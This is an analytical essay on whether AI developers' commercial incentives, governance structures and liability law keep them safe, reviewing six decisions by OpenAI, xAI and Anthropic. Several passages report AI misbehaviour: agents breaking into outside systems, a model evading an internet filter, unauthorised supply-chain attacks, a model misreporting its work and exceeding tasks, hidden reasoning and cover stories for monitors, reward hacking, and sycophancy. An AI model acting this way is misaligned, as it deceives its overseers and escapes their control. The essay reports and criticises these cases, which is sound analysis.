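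Suppose two companies each take in $10 billion a month and spend $9 billion on computers, and a delay cuts each company's revenue by a fifth. The first rents its computers by the month and can cut that bill by a fifth too, so its monthly profit falls from $1 billion to $0.8 billion. The second has signed long contracts and still owes $9 billion, so its $1 billion profit becomes a $1 billion loss, a drop ten times as large as the first company's.

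Long contracts for computing capacity can be sensible. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). When demand outran its capacity in the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion worth at short notice, at a much higher price. But a company that signs for years of capacity is in effect betting that it will have something to sell throughout those years. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Safak reports, so it needs to keep releasing new models to sustain its sales.

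Anthropic can afford a delay more easily than the totals suggest, for two reasons. First, a company that postpones a training run can use the computers to serve customers, and Anthropic has been short of capacity for serving them. Second, it held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September, and the share sale brought in over $100 billion more. Together, these would cover more than two years of its commitments even if its revenue stopped completely, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Waiting several months would therefore not bankrupt Anthropic, but it would put its share price and market position at risk.

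Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry, because the founders control a majority of the ordinary votes. A falling share price would still make it harder to pay staff in shares and raise money. Khaleej Times reports that Amodei told CNBC the company hopes to borrow at some point, and interest payments would add another expense that continues in full during a pause.

Commercial pressure to move quickly may be strongest where speed is most dangerous. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to rivals without it. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The Standard reports that the company was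 also considering a rule requiring people to review decisions in some research processes. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so such a rule would slow the work its business plan depends on.

### When safety pays

Customers are the best reason to expect a profitable company to take some care. A bank won't let an AI agent handle payments if the agent sometimes invents account numbers. Judging by the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. They probably wouldn't if its models often failed. Some customers also pay extra for a model they prefer. In August, open models processed more than half the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, but Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. These figures don't show whether customers were paying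 for safety or for better code.

A model that refuses to do harm can also protect its customers from scandal. In a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks and the only one that actively tried to dissuade the would-be attacker, according to The New Republic (2026). But customers pay to protect themselves, and they have much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from a virus. Some also want fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

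Recruits and staff can see dangers that customers can't. The New Republic gives the example of Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in February over its decision to show advertisements. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so losing a few dozen leading researchers would hurt the company. Pressure from recruits and staff is unusually valuable because it can work before any harm occurs. It is weaker when employees own shares that a delay would make less valuable. It can also weaken over time, because if the most worried people leave, those who remain are less likely to object.

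Reputation should matter too, and Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could drive customers away. Yet the companies seem to have lost little business over the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the quarter when it disclosed its first three break-ins. Its growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to models that users disliked and to stronger competition. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and told investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch. Both companies might still have grown faster without the incidents.

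Finally, revenue can help safety by paying for research, which needs expensive computers and staff. Five percent of Anthropic's revenue, if spent on safety, would have been about $230 million in 2025 and $1.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. However, the same growth also pays for stronger models, which need more safety research, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers are catching up.

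### Which harms the market corrects

These incentives work best on harms that are frequent, visible and easy to trace. The New Republic reports that Meta's agent Muse accepted a low offer for something a user was selling online and gave the buyer the user's home address without telling the user. If this happened often, users would notice, know whom to blame and switch to another product. Meta could fix the fault cheaply and would make more money by doing so.

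The incentives work poorly when any of these features is missing. Anthropic told investors that the effects of regular AI use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". A user whose concentration slowly gets worse may never connect this with a chatbot, and so never switch to another company's product. Harm from misuse is also hard to trace. If a terrorist got help from three companies' models and several textbooks, each company could say that its contribution was small.

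Catastrophes are the hardest case because they are rare. Suppose a careless company has a 1 percent chance of causing one each year and a careful company has a 0.1 percent chance. The careless company has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. Customers who judge by results will probably see two clean records, and the careless company may well have cheaper products. If the catastrophe then happens, it is too late for customers to choose differently.

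Near misses can sometimes prompt the safety measures that a catastrophe would. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect each other's plants, because they knew that an accident at one could shut them all down. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about this *Hostages of Each Other*. AI companies may be in a similar position, since a disaster caused by one could lead to a ban on all of them. But the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never produced power again, whereas sales at Anthropic and OpenAI kept rising after their agents' break-ins.

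## Decisions in which safety and revenue conflicted

The break-ins of 2026 did little visible damage to sales, so a developer that puts strangers' safety first often does so at its own expense. Enough is public about six decisions by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to compare what each company knew, what its options would have cost and what it did.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave themselves four years. They admitted in their announcement that nobody yet knew how to steer such a system. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date".

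Chips that the team used could not train the next model or serve ChatGPT's customers, so keeping the promise would have slowed OpenAI's growth somewhat. But the promise covered only a fifth of the computing capacity secured "to date", so it was a smaller commitment than it sounded. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later wrote that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity available in 2023, a fifth of it was 0.04 gigawatts, about 7 percent of the 2024 total and 2 percent of the 2025 total.

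In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it apparently didn't deliver. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never came close to getting that much and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His co-lead Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November, left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team.

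OpenAI never published how much computing power the team used, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the company had kept its promise, publishing the amount could have ended the argument. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, which is a reason for some caution about his account. But he had run the team, and Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do".

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users excessively, praising terrible business ideas and, in one widely shared exchange, congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like being agreed with, and the new reward weakened the effect of the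 one that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in a small trial preferred the new version, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery.

Waiting would have cost OpenAI little money, since customers already had a working model. But according to a New York Times investigation that November, people in the trial were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day, so waiting would have meant giving up something the company valued. Releasing the update exposed about 500 million weekly users to it. If flattery led 1 in 10,000 of them into a serious mistake, 50,000 people would be affected.

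OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained and made fun of it. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that concerns like the testers' could block future launches even when nobody could measure the problem.

Anyone could use the model, so the fault and the withdrawal are easy to verify. The testers' warning is public only because OpenAI disclosed it, which counts in the company's favour. The harm is harder to establish. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame partly on GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users, and OpenAI denies responsibility. One of those who died, 16-year-old Adam Raine, did so two weeks before the April update, so if his parents are right, withdrawing the update didn't remove the problem.

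Customers were a poor safeguard against a chatbot's flattery. Users had rejected an extremely flattering version of GPT-4o, but some were attached to a milder one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying users within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

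In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's model, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

xAI could have foreseen this. It had offered a "spicy" setting for making sexual material since the previous summer, and reporters had quickly used it to get fake nude pictures of a celebrity. By the first days of January, victims were complaining on the same network where the images appeared.

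xAI would have lost some attention and perhaps some subscribers if it had switched the feature off. Leaving it on risked bans and fines, which under British law alone can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. xAI announced $20 billion in new funding on 6 January, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed.

On 9 January xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this only made unlawful images "a premium service". Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Within a week of the first restriction, X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

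Outsiders can check this case better than any of the others. In early February, Reuters described a test in which its reporters asked Grok to make sexualised images from photographs of themselves and colleagues, often saying that the person pictured had not consented. Grok did so in 45 of the first 55 attempts. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kind of request, so the precaution was already known and not especially expensive.

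### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

By early 2026 the American military was using Claude on classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. The Defense Department wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without a person involved. Dario Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. He also argued that AI could combine scattered records, each of which the government may lawfully buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

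If Anthropic agreed, it would keep the contract, though it might lose some employees. If it refused, it would lose much more than $200 million, because the department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would push military contractors to drop Claude too. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

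Amodei refused on 26 February. The department cut its use of Claude and applied the label, and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks a few hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves wide scope for military use, including surveillance of American citizens.

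Anthropic's refusal probably achieved something, contrary to the replaceability argument that it made no difference because the Pentagon found another supplier. OpenAI faced a public backlash and within days added contract terms against deliberate domestic surveillance, and Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Without Anthropic's refusal, there might have been no argument about those terms.

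Public statements and court filings document the demand, the refusal and the retaliation, though outsiders can't see how the military used Claude. The refusal helped Anthropic commercially. Within days, Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously over the rest of the year. But Amodei could hardly have counted on this when the government was threatening his company's business.

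Two days before the refusal, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old pledge to pause. The company thus dropped one costly promise in the same week that it kept another. It may have treated them differently because the limits on surveillance and weapons restricted what a customer could do, while the pledge to pause would have restricted Anthropic's own research.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

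When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write programs that exploited them. Anthropic could sell the model to everyone, withhold it, or give it to defenders first so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

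The developer chose to give access to defenders. About 50 organisations received it, with up to $100 million in free use. According to The Blaze, a conservative news site, they included Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports widely shared software.

Anthropic presumably lost some sales, but it isn't clear how many. In a draft announcement that leaked to Fortune in March, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make the model more efficient before a general release. A company short of chips might have limited access anyway. The announcement also brought weeks of publicity, and the limited release gave some of the largest potential customers access to the model.

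The Blaze compares the episode with OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 was too risky to release, which looks quaint now that far stronger models are widely available. The comparison is only partly fair, because OpenAI was predicting that people would use GPT-2 for propaganda, whereas software makers could check their own code to confirm the flaws Mythos Preview found. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. The danger was real, but it may not have been Anthropic's only reason for the restriction.

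Restricting access didn't fully contain the model either. Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access through a contractor's system. A developer can also get a lot of value from a model it doesn't sell. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff heavily used Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" for programming, work by AI agents and generating data (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The company said it routinely trains experimental models that it never intends to release, so Model 2 is not necessarily an example of restraint.

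Caution can also annoy customers. In September Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data handling and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

By 7 August 2026, OpenAI knew that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and that a separate model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company slowed Astra's development and release. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

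OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has given no total. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives only one figure, a roughly 20 percent increase in the computing power needed to run models that are monitored. This expense is ongoing, unlike that of a two-week pause.

OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its work. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. It then resumed smaller training runs under stricter controls but kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause therefore delayed some work on future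 models, while OpenAI kept selling and improving its existing ones.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers. When people used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. At Astra's rate, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch such people, including programs that screen conversations and extra limits on suspicious accounts.

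OpenAI also tested whether models would repeat what its agents had done in July. It gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation. Such attacks corrupt software that other people will install. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's screening programs switched off. OpenAI may have trained away the misbehaviour it had already seen without removing the tendency behind it.

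On 20 September another OpenAI model, this one still in training, got around an internet filter and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, the company missed its own deadline by about two hours.

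OpenAI then paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted less than two weeks. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the two nonprofits had not verified this.

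During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, OpenAI had stopped the model from giving up when work got difficult, an improvement customers would pay for. But a more persistent agent is also more likely to look for ways around restrictions.

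OpenAI had other reasons both to release the model and to hold it back. Anthropic launched a new model on the day the news came out, which made a delay more expensive. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week. Releasing a model known to be deceptive would have been legally risky, and also bad for business because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work.

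The cancellation probably cost OpenAI a few months of sales from an upgrade. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier, and OpenAI planned to train the cancelled model further and build later models on it. Outsiders can see that the company called off the launch, but they know the test results only from its own description.

### What staff said in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

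The sources gave two main technical reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to cheat on them. The second is that developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the newest models write down less of their reasoning. Some reportedly hide it or invent a "cover story" to satisfy whoever is watching. A company that can't trust the written reasoning loses one of its main ways to tell whether a model is safe enough to sell.

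Researchers also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI said it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and cited its delay in pre-training a recent model. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

That last remark is relevant to a compromise the companies are considering. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says they would keep the full models inside the companies and give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would also give only the companies full use of the best AI, including for their own research, so it is not obviously a sacrifice for them.

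The report is weaker evidence about how common these doubts are. It names none of its sources, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes, and it doesn't give the number who work at either company. Two dozen people who chose to speak to a reporter can't represent thousands of employees. But many staff own shares or hope to, so they had a financial reason to say nothing.

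Similar complaints date back to at least March 2024, when TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* described a report for the State Department by the company Gladstone AI, which had spoken to more than 200 experts. One laboratory employee complained of a "lax approach to safety", and another feared that an AI system might escape its developer's control. By the end of July 2026, agents from two leading developers had reached outside systems, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry about containment as coming from people who are always alarmed.

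Claims from former employees who give their names are easier to assess. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, doesn't believe the company is currently cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But he fears that competition will eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, is harsher about his former employer. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarizes his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, whereas nuclear engineers and aircraft designers build in backups before anything fails. His criticism fits the history of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face break-in rather well, but it fits GPT-6.1 Astra less well because OpenAI found that problem before any customer did.

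Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, grants that people can reasonably suspect AI companies' warnings are marketing, and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. That suspicion applies much less to employees who say their own company's next product should never be sold. Representative Greg Casar has said the public deserves to hear from these employees directly, and sworn testimony would be far easier to check than anonymous quotations.

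### How much the decisions say about a company's word

A cautious decision is good evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company that cared only about profit would probably have decided differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first company would have restricted Mythos Preview with probability 0.9, and the second with probability 0.6 because it was short of chips and liked the publicity. The Bayes factor is 1.5, so the decision should raise a listener's trust only slightly. If the same companies would have refused the Pentagon with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the factor is 4. The real probabilities should also differ more for the Pentagon decision, because refusing looked so expensive at the time.

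The public record is also a biased sample. For example, a company might favour safety in 30 of 100 private choices between safety and revenue. If it announces 90 percent of those 30, and only 20 percent of the other 70 come to light, the public sees 27 choices for safety and 14 for revenue. The company would then appear to choose safety about two times out of three, even though it usually chose revenue. News coverage can create the opposite bias, because a scandal like Grok's gets more attention than a feature that a company quietly dropped.

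Nobody can observe the harm that a cautious decision prevented, but releasing the model later sometimes provides a rough check on whether the caution was needed. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after its warning, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That suggests the original fear was exaggerated. The same check would not work for Mythos Preview, because defenders used the delay to repair their software. If attackers later do little damage with an equally capable model, the delay may have been unnecessary or may have worked.

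Of the six decisions, Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon gives the most reason to trust a company's word. Anthropic kept to limits it had set in advance, against the wishes of a powerful customer, when it had good reason to expect a large loss. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the next strongest evidence, but it would be stronger if OpenAI had published the tests and had not launched another model shortly before.

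OpenAI's broken promise of computing power counts most against a developer. The promise was specific, OpenAI had the resources to keep it, and no government or rival prevented it from doing so. The computing power was also for research that OpenAI had called essential. xAI's conduct over Grok was worse for the victims, but xAI had promised so little that the case reveals more about its priorities than about whether it keeps its promises.

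No company lost its place among the leaders because of any of the six decisions. The longest interruption to training lasted weeks, and each company still had something to sell while it waited. Amodei's pledge to take as long as necessary will be harder to keep if a rival has overtaken Anthropic, its computing bills are due, and its own staff think it should not release its only new model.

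## Whether company structure and law can hold developers to their duty

If Amodei ever has to choose between his pledge and his company's position, it will matter whether anyone else can make Anthropic wait. Directors, shareholders, courts and governments all have some power over AI companies, but few can block a release.

### What "balance" requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and to consider the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

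The law doesn't set how much weight directors must give each of these interests. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 billion and carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster. Directors could release it because they expect it to help patients, or hold it back because of the danger. A court would normally accept either decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and stayed within the bounds of sound judgement. Owning shares in the company isn't a conflict by itself.

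The public benefit form mainly protects directors who give up profit for the public's sake, and rarely forces them to do so. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Boston 25 News reports his view that the public benefit form is meant to avoid this situation.

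Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, although people who own no shares would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe. In a listed company, shareholders need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a well-funded advocacy group could buy enough shares to sue. It would probably still lose if the directors had discussed the danger and recorded their reasons.

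### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has supplemented this weak legal duty with its own Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people. The trust has a single share with no financial value, so its trustees gain nothing from that share when Anthropic's profits rise.

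The share lets the trust elect four of the board's seven directors, but only three by itself. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders control that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing this director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Boston 25 News says the founders are expected to control. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, neither side could be sure of four votes.

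The founders' power comes from another single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. A majority of the seven founders decides how to use it, so four people can outvote all other shareholders combined on these matters. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then change to staggered three-year terms, which would make it hard for investors to replace the directors quickly.

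The founders can also override the trust with enough support. Before the share sale, a large supermajority of shareholders could override it. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause that required 85 percent of the votes for one route. Mowshowitz concludes that under the new structure, the founders can override the trust together with the employees, who have a special class of stock for voting on a few matters. The employees might refuse, since many of them reportedly doubt that Anthropic can safely release its strongest models, but those who own shares would lose money from a delay.

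Outside investors can do little to defend the trust. Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement in court must hold 10 percent of the relevant votes for at least a year and keep that stake throughout the case. Ten percent of a $1.5 trillion company is $150 billion. The threshold would be somewhat lower because nonvoting shares don't count, but hardly any investor could meet it. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

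A board majority could order Amodei to postpone a model and could dismiss him if he refused, but the trust can't do either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust exercises its authority by choosing directors, which is slow compared with a product launch. Anthropic's safety policy lets the trust veto some risk reports, but the board can change the policy, so the trust keeps this veto only as long as the board supports it.

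The trustees' expertise is another limit. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. The current trustees are well qualified to judge whether managers are honest and competent, but they would need technical advice to challenge Anthropic's claim that a model is safe.

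### How OpenAI's board lost a fight it had won

OpenAI's directors once had direct power that Anthropic's trustees lack. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase anyone's profits.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that many of these employees held valuable shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

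The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal as chief executive, concluded that a breakdown in trust had caused it, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dismissal therefore wasn't a clean test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. But the directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman and still had to take him back, because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A board that blocked a release would face the same threat unless enough of the staff agreed that the model was dangerous.

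The episode worried Anthropic's investors too. TIME reports that Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, assured them that it couldn't happen at Anthropic. That reassures investors who fear a sudden change of leadership, but is less reassuring to anyone who wants a board that could suddenly stop the chief executive. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and spoken with Anthropic about its trust, thought a similar crisis was possible at Anthropic.

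### OpenAI's foundation and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had the power to challenge the change and obtained conditions. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to balance them. The foundation's safety and security committee can also halt a release that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, even if the release would be profitable and Altman objects.

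Whether the committee would use this power is less certain. When the new structure began, the foundation and the corporation had nearly the same board members, so one board could hardly check the other independently. The foundation also holds shares that gain value as OpenAI grows, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such stake. The conditions may not last either. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to make its shares easier to sell.

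Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, challenged OpenAI's transformation in court, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue. The new structure survived, but the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its early promises. Since donors and the public usually can't enforce a charity's purpose, the two attorneys general remain the most important outside check on the foundation.

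### Ordinary companies with powerful founders

Google and Meta have no special public purpose for their directors to weigh. Their boards may still delay a dangerous model, because a disaster would hurt shareholders and courts rarely second-guess such decisions. But the directors could insist on a delay only if the founders let them.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither is involved in daily management, but together they could force Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to hold back a model by threatening to replace the directors who support him. At Meta, the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is also the chief executive. He owns about 13 percent of the company's value but controls roughly 61 percent of the votes, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026).

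In a 2026 dispute with Meta's board, Zuckerberg wanted a new class of stock that would let him sell shares without losing control, and directors thought this unfair to other shareholders. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained* reports that the three directors who oversaw the negotiations discussed resigning if he wouldn't change his position. They obtained a compromise, including limits on how quickly he can sell, so they had some power. But if directors can only resign, they can't stop an AI release when Zuckerberg is willing to accept their resignations.

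Founder control can also help safety. If Zuckerberg decided to delay a model for a year, impatient investors couldn't remove him. The same is true of Anthropic's founders while they agree with each other. How well this structure protects the public depends on how well the people in control judge the danger.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law gives people outside the company some influence. If courts make a developer pay for the harm it causes, the developer has a reason to prevent that harm, whatever its directors think of the company's public purpose.

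Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. American courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even with reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives.

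Training a frontier model might qualify for strict liability if developers are right about its dangers, though a court would have to extend the doctrine to software. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when experts disagree. A company would also have a reason to consider whether to train the model at all, since it would have to pay for any harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

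Strict liability and negligence both deter less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, which would be worth $10 billion to society. Under strict liability, the precaution saves a company with assets of $1.5 trillion an average of $150 million. Under negligence, it saves an average of $300 million, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If the precaution costs $200 million, it is worthwhile for the company only under negligence, and if it costs $1 billion, it isn't worthwhile under either rule.

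The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would impose punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victims, when a smaller accident revealed that a developer had risked a catastrophe too large for it to pay for. Suppose that in the example, skipping the precaution also raises the chance of such an accident by 10 percentage points. If the developer had to pay $100 billion for each such accident, skipping the precaution would cost it another $10 billion on average, which equals the extra harm to society. The developer would then find the precaution worthwhile even if it cost $1 billion.

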